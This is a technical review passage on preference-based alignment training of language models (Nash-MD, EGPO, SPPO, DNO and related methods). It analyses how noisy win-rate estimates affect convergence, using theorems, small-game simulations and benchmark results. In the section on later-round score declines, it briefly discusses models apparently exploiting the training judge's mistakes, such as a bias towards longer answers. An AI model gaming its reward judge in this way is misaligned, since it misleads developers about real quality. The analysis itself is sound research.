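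The guarantee requires the gradient to be small only near the best response to the current policy. It also requires β to exceed a minimum, which for a policy stored as a table of probabilities depends on the smallest probability of any response under the reference policy. The step size shrinks as 1/t, and the number of comparisons per update grows in proportion to t. For a single prompt and a policy stored as a table, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε updates and 1/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. With many prompts and shared parameters, it takes on the order of 1/ε² updates and 1/ε⁴ comparisons, so cutting the error tenfold can take 10,000 times as many comparisons.

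The batches must grow because Tiapkin and colleagues measure a policy by how much a best response gains against it, and that best response changes with every noisy update to the policy. In ordinary training towards a fixed objective, the error from noise scales with the square of the step size, so smaller steps reduce it faster than they reduce progress. The changing best response adds an error term proportional to the step size itself. Smaller steps reduce this term only as fast as they reduce progress, so only larger batches can lower it relative to progress.

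They point out that EGPO's theorem implicitly needs growing batches for the same reason. The reweighted inequality shows that this requirement comes from the proof. When policies are tabular, Nash-MD reaches the regularized equilibrium with a single opponent per round. It is an open question whether shared parameters make growing batches necessary.

To remove the minimum on β, Tiapkin and colleagues add a second anchor. Training proceeds in stages, and during each stage a further penalty of strength β/ζ pulls the policy towards the result of the previous stage. For a small ζ, the combined pull is strong enough for the first theorem to apply. After k stages,

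KL(π* ‖ π_k) ≤ (1 + ζ/2)^(−k) · KL(π* ‖ π_0) + 2ε/β²

where ε is the squared error with which each stage solves its own game. At β = 0.1, a floor of 0.1 requires ε = 0.0005. The payoff gradients of all responses, which are in the same units as win rates, must then agree to within about ±0.022. A single estimate from five votes has a standard deviation of up to 0.22, so each stage has to average over many comparisons. Even so, the total number of comparisons is of the same order as before. The original reference stays in place throughout, so the method still aims for the regularized equilibrium.

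### What a stronger pull costs

Increasing β lowers the floor and speeds up convergence, but it moves the target away from the original equilibrium. Suppose A beats B two times in three and the reference policy gives each probability 1/2. The original equilibrium puts all its probability on A. The regularized equilibrium puts 84% on A at β = 0.1, with a duality gap of 0.05 in the original game, and 54% at β = 1, with a gap of 0.15.

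*The Harder Path* (2026) states that, for zero-sum games in general, the gap of the regularized equilibrium is at most proportional to the penalty strength β. With a uniform reference, the gap is at most 2β log N. The regularized equilibrium is therefore close to the original one when the penalty is weak enough, and Zhou and colleagues set β = ε/(4 log N) to reach a gap of ε with exact win rates.

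Under noise, a weaker pull must also control the errors. By Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability by the KL divergence, a policy at distance H from π* has a gap at most √(2H) larger than that of π*. Combined with the Nash-MD bound for shrinking steps, this gives

expected gap(last policy) ≤ 2β log N + 1/(β√T)

The best β makes the two terms equal, and the gap then falls as T^(−1/4). For 100 responses and a gap of 0.1, β is 0.0054 and the bound requires about 14 million rounds. With one opponent per round, the average policy has the same guarantee after about 8,300 rounds. Both round counts are upper bounds, so the true difference may be smaller.

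Noise also greatly slows convergence in other theorems about the last policy. *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2024) proves a rate of about 1/T with exact feedback and T^(−1/7) with noisy feedback, so halving the error takes twice as many rounds in the first case and 128 times as many in the second. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) proves a rate of t^(−1/4) for an algorithm that varies the regularization during training, when players see only the outcomes of their own choices. At that rate, halving the gap takes 16 times as many games, compared with 32 times as many under the fifth-root rate of Cai and colleagues.

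### Moving the reference instead of weakening the pull

Lowering the mutation rate μ or β over time is slow because the step size has to fall with it, as Abe and colleagues note for mutation. They instead keep μ fixed and periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. MPO does the same with its KL penalty. Both papers prove that each regularized equilibrium is strictly closer to the original game's set of equilibria than the one before, and that the sequence converges to that set.

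These proofs assume that every stage reaches its equilibrium, though Wang and colleagues also extend theirs to approximate solutions. Under noise, a stage of finite length ends near the noise floor, and the next stage uses that noisy policy as its reference. Replacing the reference after every round would cancel the pull toward it, and the policy would drift to extremes again. Each stage must be long enough, and its steps small enough, that its progress exceeds the noise it passes to the next stage.

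*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing β by dropping regularization. It proves that if some equilibrium gives every response positive probability, the last policy of optimistic multiplicative weights converges to an equilibrium of the original game, exponentially fast after an initial period. The proof assumes exact win rates, and optimistic methods rely on a cancellation that noise removes.

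### When a weak pull leaves responses unsampled

A small β can also cause a failure that has nothing to do with inaccurate estimates. Nan and colleagues construct a game in which INPO, with n pairs per round, has a duality gap above a fixed constant in every round up to T with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ e^(1/(4β))

At β = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the condition never holds, so the result never applies. At β = 0.01, INPO can train on 900 million pairs and still fail with 95% probability. The responses that would expose the policy's weakness are so improbable that training almost never samples them, and more precise win rates for the sampled responses don't help.

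The proposed remedy, ENPO, draws some responses from a separate policy that searches for poorly covered parts of the game. It uses a fixed step size of 2β/(1 + 4β²), about 0.19 at β = 0.1. To control noise, it scores all responses collected so far against t fresh opponents in round t, which takes about t³ verdicts, or a million in round 100. The regret is of order √T, with no exponential dependence on 1/β. The guarantee covers the average policy or the best round's policy, but not the last round's.

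A second version lowers the regret to order log T, even though each verdict is still a single random vote. In a regularized game, an error in the estimated preferences adds only its square, divided by β, to the regret. Squared errors shrink roughly as 1/t as data accumulate, so their sum grows as log T. This version requires solving the estimated game exactly in every round.

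## Simulations on small preference games

In a game with only a few responses, researchers can compute the equilibrium and measure how far a policy is from it. They can also run the same algorithm with exact and with noisy win rates and attribute any difference in the results to the noise. The comparison is valid only if nothing else changes, but the published experiments often change the step size too.

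### Noise with nothing else to learn

*Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) isolates the effect of noise by having a learner play rock-paper-scissors for a million rounds against an opponent that always chooses each option with probability 1/3. All options then have the same true payoff, so only errors can change the learner's probabilities. In each round the learner sees payoffs with fresh Gaussian errors, multiplies the running total of these payoffs by the current step size, and exponentiates the result to get its probabilities. The step size shrinks as t^(−0.75), t^(−0.5) or t^(−0.25), with the same errors in all three cases.

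If the error in each round has a standard deviation of 1, the total error after T rounds has a standard deviation of √T. After a million rounds, multiplying this by the step size gives 0.03, 1 and 32 for the three step sizes. At 0.03, the probabilities stay within a few percentage points of 1/3. At 1, the final policy varies from run to run, and the probability of rock had a variance of 0.048 across runs, compared with a theoretical value of 0.049. At 32, one option usually has nearly all the probability.

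The threshold, 1/√t, is the same as in the theorems on the last policy. But in this simulation, a shrinking step size also scales down old errors, whereas multiplicative weights would keep them. The opponent never changes, so the simulation leaves out the feedback in self-play, where a lopsided policy leads to lopsided opponents.

### Multiplicative weights, optimism and mutation

Abe and colleagues compare plain multiplicative weights, its optimistic form and their own mutation-driven form (M2WU), with two separate policies playing each other. They use four games: a biased rock-paper-scissors, a game with five options and many equilibria, and random games with 25 and 100 options. In the biased game, rock beats scissors by 3 points and the other wins are worth 1 point, so the equilibrium strategy is to play paper 60% of the time and rock and scissors 20% each. All results show the duality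 gap of the last policies, averaged over 100 runs.

With exact payoffs, η = 0.1 and a mutation rate μ of 0.1, plain multiplicative weights does not converge. M2WU with a fixed reference quickly settles at a small gap, below the guaranteed bound of 2μ. The optimistic method and M2WU with a reference replaced every 100 rounds both converge to the equilibrium, and M2WU does so faster. Chen and colleagues, who proved that exact optimistic updates converge, show how training typically proceeds in a three-response cycle. When it starts near a policy that always gives one response, it first oscillates and then approaches the equilibrium.

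For the noisy runs, Abe and colleagues add a fresh Gaussian error with standard deviation 0.1 to every payoff in every round. They also lower η to 0.001 and replace the reference only every 20,000 rounds. Plain and optimistic multiplicative weights oscillate and stay far from equilibrium, while both versions of M2WU do better in all four games. The version with a moving reference is slower but ends closer to equilibrium.

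Noise may not be the main reason the optimistic method fails here, because the step size is 100 times smaller than in the exact runs. In a linear approximation near the equilibrium of the biased game, optimism reduces H, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy, by a fraction of about 0.6η² per round. A tenfold reduction therefore takes about 400 rounds at η = 0.1 but 3.8 million at η = 0.001, even with exact payoffs. The pull from mutation is proportional to ημ, so M2WU with a fixed reference needs only about 10,000 rounds at the smaller step size.

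The appendix has a better test, which repeats the noisy runs in the two smallest games at five step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. The optimistic method converges at none of them. At η = 0.1 it converges with exact payoffs, so noise must cause the failure there. The linear approximation also explains why tuning the step size doesn't help. Smaller steps weaken the noise and the optimistic pull equally. The noise raises each player's H by about 0.0028η² per round, and the pull balances this at H ≈ 0.005 for every η, which is the distance from an even split between two responses to a 55:45 split. Under mutation, smaller steps do lower the noise floor.

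M2WU also performs better when the step size shrinks as t^(−3/4). But it needs small steps when the mutation rate is low. With μ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, it fails even with exact payoffs.

These experiments have much less noise than language-model training. Payoffs in the biased game range from −3 to 3, so an error of 0.1 is equivalent to an error of 0.017 in win rate. Estimating a response's win rate that accurately can take 900 opponents, with one vote per opponent. With five opponents, the variance would be 180 times larger.

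### Exact and sampled runs of EGPO

Zhou and colleagues test EGPO on random games that resemble preference data more closely. For each pair of responses, they draw the preference probability uniformly between 0 and 1. They run several games in each of these settings:

| Policy | Responses | Win rates | β | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 10 | Exact | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| Table | 10 | Exact | 0.01 | 0.02 |
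| Table | 10 | Exact | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Table | 10 | 100 samples per update | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Neural network | 100 | Exact | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Neural network | 100 | 100 samples per update | 0.1 | 0.001 |

In the exact tabular runs, EGPO's duality gap in the regularized game shrinks exponentially, as the theorem predicts. Its lead over the other methods is largest at β = 0.01. At larger β, the regularized multiplicative-weights update does about as well, although Zhou and colleagues state a guarantee only for its average policy. The run at β = 0.1 converges even though its step size is about twice the maximum that EGPO's theorem allows for ten responses, which supports the view that this limit is too strict.

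Nash-MD levels off above zero in the same runs, so a plateau is not always a sign of noise. In the simulations, the reference policy has a weight of 0.125 in the mixture that supplies Nash-MD's opponents. The theory uses a weight of ηβ, which is at most 0.01 here, and the larger weight changes where training settles.

The sampled runs provide limited evidence about noise because Zhou and colleagues plot them without stating results, and no sampled run has an exact counterpart with the same β and η. For the table at β = 0.01, the sampled run has a step size 100 times smaller. For the neural network, both β and η differ.

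The noise in these runs is substantial. Each sample compares two randomly chosen responses with the same opponent, and the 100 samples are spread across ten responses. If each comparison is a single verdict, the error in a response's estimated win rate has a standard deviation of up to about 0.15 near the equilibrium. An estimate based on one vote against each of 11 opponents would be equally noisy.

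At this noise level, the balance between pull and noise described in the previous section predicts a floor of about 0.0002 nats at η = 0.0002 and 0.02 nats at η = 0.02. EGPO's theorem gives 31 nats for both step sizes. Sampled runs at several step sizes with β held fixed would show which formula is closer, but Zhou and colleagues use only one step size in their table of sampled runs.

### Oscillation and collapse without noise

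Unstable training isn't necessarily a result of noise either. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse repeated rounds of Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a loss on pairs of responses, assuming exact preference probabilities and perfect optimization. One round is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α) · exp(η P(y ≻ μ_t))

Here μ_t is the opponents' distribution. A fraction λ of opponents comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed policy π_0. The parameter α controls how closely the reference follows the current policy. With λ = 1 and α = 1 − ηβ, this is exactly the regularized multiplicative-weights update. (Their paper writes β for the quantity called η here.)

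Take a three-response cycle in which each response beats the next with probability 1/2 + a, and let π_ref and π_0 be uniform. The uniform policy is then a fixed point, but it is unstable if

α² + η²λ²a²/3 > 1

Near the uniform policy, one round multiplies the deviation in log-probabilities by α and adds a perpendicular movement of ηλa/√3 times the original deviation. The squared length of the deviation is therefore multiplied by α² + (ηλa)²/3. If this factor exceeds 1, the policy spirals outwards and keeps oscillating. When α = 1, this happens at any step size.

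In rock-paper-scissors (a = 1/2) with all opponents drawn from the current policy, self-play is stable only when η is below about 2.1 at β = 0.1 and below 0.24 at β = 0.01. Drawing half the opponents from the fixed policy raises the limit at β = 0.01 to 0.96.

Chen and colleagues also prove that training converges from any starting point, for any preferences, if

α + (ηλ/2) ‖P − 1/2‖ < 1

The norm is the largest factor by which the matrix of preference margins can stretch a vector. Substituting α = 1 − ηβ turns the condition into β > (λ/2)‖P − 1/2‖, which does not depend on η. With λ = 1, this requires β > 0.43 for rock-paper-scissors and β above about 16 for a strict ordering of 100 responses. Measuring the distance between policies by the range of their differences in log-probability gives a better condition, β > λ/2, for any number of responses. But both conditions are stricter than necessary,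 because MPO's theorem guarantees convergence for any positive β when all opponents come from the current policy and the steps are small enough.

When preferences are strongly transitive, the policy collapses instead of oscillating. Strong transitivity means the responses can be ranked, and a response's advantage over another is at least as large as its advantage over anything ranked between them. Preferences computed from scores with the Bradley–Terry formula are always strongly transitive. If α = 1 and no two adjacent responses in the ranking are equivalent, the policy converges to always giving the top response. A pull towards a fixed reference policy prevents full collapse, but the final policy becomes more extreme as β falls.

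This collapse solves the preference game, since always giving the top response has a duality gap of zero. It is still a problem if the developer wants varied answers or if the top response leads by a tiny margin. Oscillation, by contrast, is a failure even when measured by the duality gap.

Strong transitivity also limits the error from sampling opponents. Chen and colleagues prove that, under this condition, IPO ranks the responses correctly whatever the distribution of opponents. If all responses face the same few opponents, an unlucky draw can change the size of the estimated differences but cannot reverse them unless the judge's verdicts differ from the exact probabilities.

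To test the theory on realistic preferences, Chen and colleagues use HelpSteer, a dataset of model responses that people rated on five attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. They take four responses for each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair, they pick one attribute at random and convert the difference in ratings into a preference probability. This produces 4,924 strongly transitive games and 118 with cycles. The cycles arise because different pairs use different attributes, so their number is weak evidence of how often people's preferences are cyclic.

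The simulations run 3,000 rounds of exact updates on each game, starting from the uniform policy. On average, larger α and larger ηλ produce stronger oscillations in the cyclic games and less varied final policies in the transitive ones. Oscillation strength varies greatly from game to game.

### Noise fixed once and noise redrawn every round

Chen and colleagues then add noise to one cyclic and one strongly transitive game from this collection. They replace each preference probability with the result of five random votes, keep the resulting matrix for all 3,000 rounds, and repeat this with 50 sampled matrices.

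Convergence, oscillation and collapse all still occur. The 50 runs look much alike when updates are gentle, but when updates are aggressive they differ in when collapse begins and in the timing and size of the oscillations. Averaging their policies can then hide the oscillations, because the peaks of some runs cancel the troughs of others. Averaging the runs' duality gaps instead, as Abe and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

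The votes in this test stay fixed across rounds, so they define a slightly different game, and training moves toward that game's equilibrium. Like judge error, the resulting error does not go away with more rounds. The test does not show what happens when training estimates win rates afresh in every round. In the transitive example, the best response beats two of its rivals 73% of the time and the third 88% of the time. With five votes per pair, it loses the majority to at least one of them in about a quarter of the sampled matrices. The two middle responses are equally good, but five votes cannot tie, so one of them beats the other in every sampled matrix.

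A calculation for two equally good responses shows how much the distinction matters. The share of five votes that one response wins has a standard deviation of 0.22 around one half. In each round, the log-odds between the two responses change by η times the deviation from one half. Fixed votes add the same error T times, so the log-odds grow in proportion to T. Fresh votes partly cancel, so the log-odds grow only as √T. If there is a pull of strength β, fixed votes shift the log-odds permanently by the deviation divided by β, while fresh votes leave a fluctuation that shrinks with the step size. The standard deviations of the log-odds are:

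| Setting | Votes fixed once | Votes redrawn every round |
|---|---|---|
| No pull, η = 0.1, after 3,000 rounds | 67 | 1.2 |
| No pull, η = 0.01, after 3,000 rounds | 6.7 | 0.12 |
| β = 0.1, η = 0.1, long run | 2.2 | 0.16 |
| β = 0.1, η = 0.01, long run | 2.2 | 0.05 |

For two responses that should be equally likely, log-odds of 2.2 mean a 90:10 split, and log-odds of 0.16 mean 54:46. A smaller step size reduces the long-run error only if new votes are drawn at each iteration.

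Both kinds of noise occur in practice. The noise is fixed when a developer collects votes once and reuses them in every round, or uses a judge model trained on a limited set of votes. It is redrawn in the exploration method of Nan and colleagues, which uses new opponents and verdicts in every round.

Chen and colleagues repeat the test with direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used loss that assumes the Bradley–Terry formula. Under aggressive updates, different sampled versions of the transitive game collapse in completely different ways, and some runs oscillate temporarily. The researchers attribute this partly to DPO's stricter stability conditions. The votes again stay fixed, so the result shows sensitivity to errors in the preferences, not to fresh sampling noise.

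### Neural networks in small games

Most of these simulations store a separate probability for each response and estimate every response's payoff in every round. They leave out the generalization between similar responses that language models depend on.

Zhou and colleagues' neural-network runs test little of this. Their network has hidden layers of ten units and produces probabilities for 100 responses, so an update for one response also affects the others. But the preferences are random, so responses that the network treats alike are no more likely than others to have similar win rates. Two polite refusals from a language model, by contrast, usually would have similar win rates.

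Tiapkin and colleagues test generalization between games instead. Their network takes four numbers describing a game as input and outputs probabilities for 100 responses. Each update uses 128 random games, with β = 0.01 and a uniform reference. They repeat each experiment with 25 random seeds and tune the learning rate of every baseline over five values from 0.00003 to 0.003. This comparison is fairer than that of Zhou and colleagues, who give all methods the same step size.

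In one experiment, moving the method's second anchor gradually towards the current policy gives better results than replacing it at intervals. A gradually moving anchor averages over many noisy policies, so it may pass on less noise, but the experiment does not separate this effect from other benefits of gradual movement.

The network in these runs also introduces optimization error, because a limited number of gradient steps may not reach the policy the exact update gives. In a small game, researchers can compute that policy and measure this error separately from the noise, but with a language model they can observe only the combined effect.

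## Experiments on language models

Researchers cannot compute the equilibrium of a language model's preference game because each prompt has too many possible responses. Experiments therefore track progress indirectly, usually by how often the trained model's answers beat those of a fixed model. In 2024, Wu and colleagues used such a score to test SPPO with noisier win rates. They trained the same model with each win rate estimated from five responses (K = 5) and from two (K = 2), and concluded that the method is robust to estimation noise.

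### SPPO with two opponents and with five

Both runs started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, and lasted three rounds. The scores come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. This judge tends to favour longer answers, so the benchmark also gives a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for this.

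| Round | Length-controlled, K = 2 | Length-controlled, K = 5 | Raw, K = 2 | Raw, K = 5 | Characters per answer, K = 2 | Characters per answer, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.85% | 24.79% | 23.53% | 23.51% | 1,948 | 1,855 |
| 2 | 26.91% | 26.89% | 27.24% | 27.62% | 1,999 | 2,019 |
| 3 | 28.26% | 28.53% | 28.22% | 31.02% | 1,961 | 2,163 |

Both runs gained more than 11 points over the starting model's length-controlled win rate of 17.11%, and they finished 0.27 points apart. The runs are much more alike than the labels "two opponents" and "five opponents" imply, because both choose the winner and the loser from five responses, and K affects only the size of the training target. If the judge is certain about the chosen pair, the K = 2 run has a smaller step size than the K = 5 run but no extra noise.

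Even the smaller step may have made little difference. The gradient of SPPO's squared error is proportional to the target minus the change in log-probability so far. With η = 1,000, the targets are as large as 400 at K = 5 and 250 at K = 2, probably far larger than the change that one pass over the data can produce. If so, the gradient at K = 2 is close to five eighths of the gradient at K = 5 for almost every response. Adam-type optimizers, which are standard for language models, largely cancel such a constant factor. The two runs may therefore be nearly the same experiment, in which case their results would agree whether or not noise matters.

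The benchmark is also too small to detect moderate harm. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 30% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The difference between two runs has a standard error of about 2.3 points if their results are independent, and about 1.6 points if their results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. If length-controlled rates are about as uncertain, the K = 2 run could have lost around a third of the total gain from training without the benchmark showing it. This calculation leaves out variation between training runs, because each setting has only one run.

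The raw win rates of the K = 2 and K = 5 runs are equal in the first round and 2.8 points apart in the third. That gap is between 1.2 and 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a difference. Over the same period, answers from the K = 5 run grew by 17%, while those from the K = 2 run hardly grew. A smaller step at K = 2 could explain this, since it would slow any drift towards longer answers, but so could chance. Wu and colleagues also announce a run at K = 3 but tabulate only K = 2 and K = 5.

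### What a win rate against one opponent can miss

The theorems predict that noise pushes the last policy towards extremes when preferences are cyclic or several responses are equally good. A benchmark with a fixed opponent may not detect this damage. If two answers are equally likely to beat GPT-4 Turbo's, a model that always gives the first answer gets the same score as a model that alternates between the two.

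With cyclic preferences, collapse can even raise the benchmark score. Suppose the benchmark opponent always answers B in the 2/3 cycle used earlier. A policy that has collapsed to always answering A beats it two times in three, while the equilibrium policy beats it only half the time. But the collapsed policy would lose two times in three to an opponent that always answers C.

A separate measurement gives some evidence against total collapse. Wu and colleagues let each model write sixteen answers per prompt and had SPPO's judge pick the best one. Picking the best answer raised the length-controlled win rate by 5.3 points for the starting model and by 3.9, 4.3 and 3.6 points after rounds one, two and three at K = 5. Since this can only help if the answers differ in quality, the model still produced answers of varying quality after three rounds. But the measurement can't detect the loss of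 one of two equally good answers, and slow damage would not show up within three rounds.

### More samples per prompt in Direct Nash Optimization

Tsai and colleagues re-implemented the practical version of DNO and varied the number of responses per prompt. In late 2024, they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 for three rounds, using ratings from GPT-4o. In the main runs, Llama's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o started at 31.7% and reached 45.3%, while Mistral's started at 6.8% and reached 18.4%. In separate runs, varying the number of responses from one to seven changed this win rate by at most 2.1 points.

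This is weak evidence about noise in win rates, because the practical version of DNO never averages a response's results against other responses. GPT-4o rates each response on a fixed rubric, and training uses pairs whose ratings differ by at least a set margin. Extra responses provide more candidates for these pairs but do not make any rating more accurate. Training can even use one response per prompt, because a "gold" response from a stronger model is also a candidate.

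The minimum margin is more relevant to noise. When two ratings are close, a small error can reverse their order, so a larger margin should remove many of the wrongly ordered pairs. If such pairs did serious damage, raising the margin should noticeably improve the win rate. In runs with margins from 1 to 5, the win rate varied by at most 2.4 points. But a larger margin also discards data, which could offset the benefit.

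Changing the judge had a larger effect for one of the models. Tsai and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the rater with an open-weight model from the same family as the model in training. This preserved 62% of the gain for Llama and 82% for Mistral, losses of about 5 and 2 points. Part of the loss may come from the evaluation, because GPT-4o also judged the final answers and may favour models trained on its own ratings and gold responses.

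Noise could also explain a result for DNO, whose practical version mixes pairs from earlier rounds into each new round's training data. Variants that dropped this replay, removed the gold responses, or trained only on pairs in which the gold response won each scored between 6 and 10 points below the full procedure. Replay averages over several rounds' data, which should reduce sampling noise, but it also provides more training data and keeps the policy from moving too far from its earlier versions. The experiments do not separate these effects, and each configuration was run only once.

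### Confident verdicts on near-identical responses

The judge in SPPO's experiments is PairRM, a model with 0.4 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues argue that PairRM's overconfidence destabilizes SPPO. They used a small language model to convert the winning and losing responses into vectors, then measured the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Even when this similarity exceeded 0.9, PairRM often produced a large margin, so training pushed apart the probabilities of two answers that mean nearly the same thing.

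Their method, S-SPPO, shrinks the target for such pairs. If ŵ is the estimated win rate and S is the similarity between the winner and the loser, with negative values set to zero, the corrected win rate is

1/2 + (1 − S)(ŵ − 1/2)

For a winner with ŵ = 0.9, the corrected value is 0.54 at S = 0.9 and 0.82 at S = 0.2. The loser's target shrinks by the same factor. S-SPPO also adds a penalty that keeps the model's internal representations of the two responses apart, because Chen and colleagues worry that weaker targets could make the model stop distinguishing similar responses.

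They prove that a correction of this type preserves the structure of the preference game. Similarity is symmetric, so the two corrected preference probabilities for a pair still add up to one. The correction never reverses a preference, so a response that beats all others remains the equilibrium, but in a cyclic game the equilibrium can move. The proof assumes that each preference probability shrinks according to that pair's similarity, whereas the algorithm shrinks the winner's entire estimated win rate according to how similar the winner is to the loser. If these two responses are nearly identical, the algorithm also discounts almost all of the winner's victories over the other three responses.

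On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries, the scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct move in opposite directions, while both methods improve on Mistral:

| Model and method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SPPO | 31.0 | 30.1 | 29.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, S-SPPO | 30.0 | 30.6 | 31.5 |
| Mistral-7B, SPPO | 18.7 | 20.4 | 23.3 |
| Mistral-7B, S-SPPO | 21.5 | 21.8 | 23.9 |

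SPPO's score on Llama fell by 1.2 points, which could easily be chance, since a score near 30% on 500 queries has a standard error of about 2 points. Chen and colleagues call this decline a severe performance collapse, which is too strong. The same SPPO models improved from 35.7% to 44.8% on AlpacaEval. On MT-Bench, a test with 80 two-turn conversations, their first-turn scores rose slightly, but their second-turn scores fell, lowering the average from 8.01 to 7.93 out of 10.

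An ablation on Llama-3-8B tests the two parts of S-SPPO, corrected targets and a penalty, separately and together. After three rounds, the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate is 44.79% with neither part, 46.16% with corrected targets alone, 45.20% with the penalty alone, and 47.46% with both. The gain from correcting the targets is less than one standard error. The baseline with neither part also has exactly the same scores in all three rounds as the models released by SPPO's developers. It therefore seems to come from their training runs, so small differences in software or checkpoint selection could account for some of the gain.

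The study also does not separate judge error from sampling noise. K is always 5, and the correction shrinks errors in the target regardless of their source. Suppose five responses are equally good and similar to one another, with S = 0.9, and the judge picks an arbitrary winner for each pair. The top response then has an average estimated win rate of 0.76, as calculated earlier for coin-toss verdicts. The correction lowers this to about 0.53, and would do the same if the verdicts were random votes from a well-calibrated judge.

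The correction also reduces the average step. To control for this, an experimenter could compute the factor 1 − S for each prompt, then shuffle the factors among the prompts. The average step would stay the same, but the corrections would no longer target similar pairs. If the shuffled version worked as well, the benefit would come from smaller updates rather than from handling near-identical responses correctly.

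Overconfident estimates do more harm when their errors share a direction. PairRM always returns the same estimate for the same two texts, so repeating the query does not reduce the error. If its estimates on near-identical pairs are arbitrary, though, they may favour one wording for one prompt and the opposite wording for the next. A neural network that generalizes across prompts would then average out much of the error, as it does with sampling noise. Errors in a consistent direction, such as a preference for longer answers, accumulate instead. S-SPPO does not seem to correct this kind of error. After three rounds on Llama, its answers averaged 2,287 characters, compared with 2,128 for SPPO.

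### Why scores fall in later rounds

Other methods have shown larger declines. Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with repeated rounds of DPO and IPO, using the same prompts, judge and rule for choosing pairs as they used for SPPO. The general-ability score in this table is the average over six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The starting model scored 65.74.

| Method | Round | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | Characters per answer | General ability |
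|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 23.81% | 1,723 | 65.62 |
| DPO | 2 | 24.23% | 2,028 | 65.38 |
| DPO | 3 | 22.30% | 2,189 | 64.52 |
| IPO | 1 | 23.78% | 1,693 | 66.52 |
| IPO | 2 | 21.08% | 2,660 | 64.66 |
| IPO | 3 | 20.06% | 2,760 | 64.72 |
| SPPO | 1 | 24.79% | 1,855 | 66.67 |
| SPPO | 2 | 26.89% | 2,019 | 66.75 |
| SPPO | 3 | 28.53% | 2,163 | 66.40 |

IPO's decline on AlpacaEval is about two standard errors, so it is probably real, while DPO's could be due to chance. DPO's decline in general ability between rounds 2 and 3 comes entirely from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, where its score fell from 39.95% to 32.30%. Its average over the other five tests rose.

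PairRM's scores provide the best clue to the cause. By those scores, each new round's model beat the previous one under all three methods, and IPO's final model even beat SPPO's. Sampling noise should lower a model's score under the training judge as well as under other judges, because noisy updates are worse at finding responses that win. If the score rises under the training judge but falls elsewhere, this suggests that the model is exploiting the training judge's mistakes. Wu and colleagues suspect that PairRM favours longer answers, which fits the 63% growth in the length of IPO's answers. Selecting checkpoints by their PairRM win rate probably strengthened the effect.

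Wu and colleagues suggest that the general-ability scores reflect an alignment tax, meaning that training towards human preferences can weaken some of a model's other abilities. This would happen even with a perfect judge and exact win rates if people preferred a style of answer that does badly on such tests.

The losses provide a third explanation. DPO and IPO constrain only the difference between the winner's and the loser's log-probability changes, so training can widen the gap by making both responses less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls further. The lost probability then goes to responses that nobody has compared. SPPO sets a separate target for each response, which could explain why its AlpacaEval scores kept rising with the same number of sampled responses and the same judge.

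Sampling noise may still have contributed, because no run varied it while keeping everything else fixed. Some of the smaller declines may not be real. On GSM8K, Wu and colleagues found that three rounds of SPPO lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 75.9% to 74.9%. Chen and colleagues tested SPPO on the same model with a different scoring procedure and found a rise from 76.4% to 78.2%.

Results from longer training indirectly support the explanation based on judge error. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a model on tasks the model generates, and trains the judge alongside it. Two earlier self-play methods, R-Zero and G-Zero, peak in the second iteration and then decline, while J-Zero improves through the tenth. Removing one of the two kinds of data used to adapt the judge lowers performance by 1.64 points, and removing the other lowers it by 0.97. Adapting the judge therefore seems to help, but J-Zero also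 differs from the earlier methods in other ways, and its game is not the preference game studied here.

### Training and testing with the same judge

An experimenter can remove judge error by treating one judge's preferences as the truth. Zhou and colleagues do this in their test of EGPO on Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. A second copy of the model, trained on preference data, supplies the preferences in training and also scores the results. The prompts come from a safety dataset, β is 0.1, and each method trains for ten passes over the data. These are the win rates against the reference policy:

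| Method | Pass 1 | Pass 5 | Best pass | Pass 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 62.5% | 76.9% | 77.4% (pass 8) | 75.2% |
| Nash-MD | 56.7% | 69.8% | 72.9% (pass 10) | 72.9% |
| Regularized multiplicative weights | 55.5% | 70.1% | 72.8% (pass 6) | 70.7% |
| MPO | 57.7% | 58.0% | 71.9% (pass 7) | 66.3% |

EGPO's best models also beat those of every other method in direct comparisons, though only narrowly against MPO, with win rates between 50.6% and 53.1%. They beat regularized multiplicative weights about 57% of the time. The margin over regularized multiplicative weights is larger than the small-game simulations would suggest, since the two methods converged about equally fast there at β = 0.1 with exact win rates. Noise could have widened the gap, but so could imperfect optimization or a learning rate that happened to suit EGPO. Zhou and colleagues did not test the effect of noise by repeating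 the comparison with more opponents.

Several methods decline in the later passes, and judge error cannot be the reason here. EGPO's decline is small enough to be chance. Each win rate comes from ten responses to each of 100 prompts, so its standard error is about 1.5 to 4.5 points, depending on how much the results for the same prompt vary. MPO's fall of 5.6 points over three passes is harder to attribute to chance. MPO also jumped from 58.5% to 71.9% between the sixth and seventh passes, and a change this abrupt suggests a cause other than the slow accumulation of sampling noise. MPO drew its training responses at a lower temperature than EGPO, so the two methods learned from different kinds of responses.

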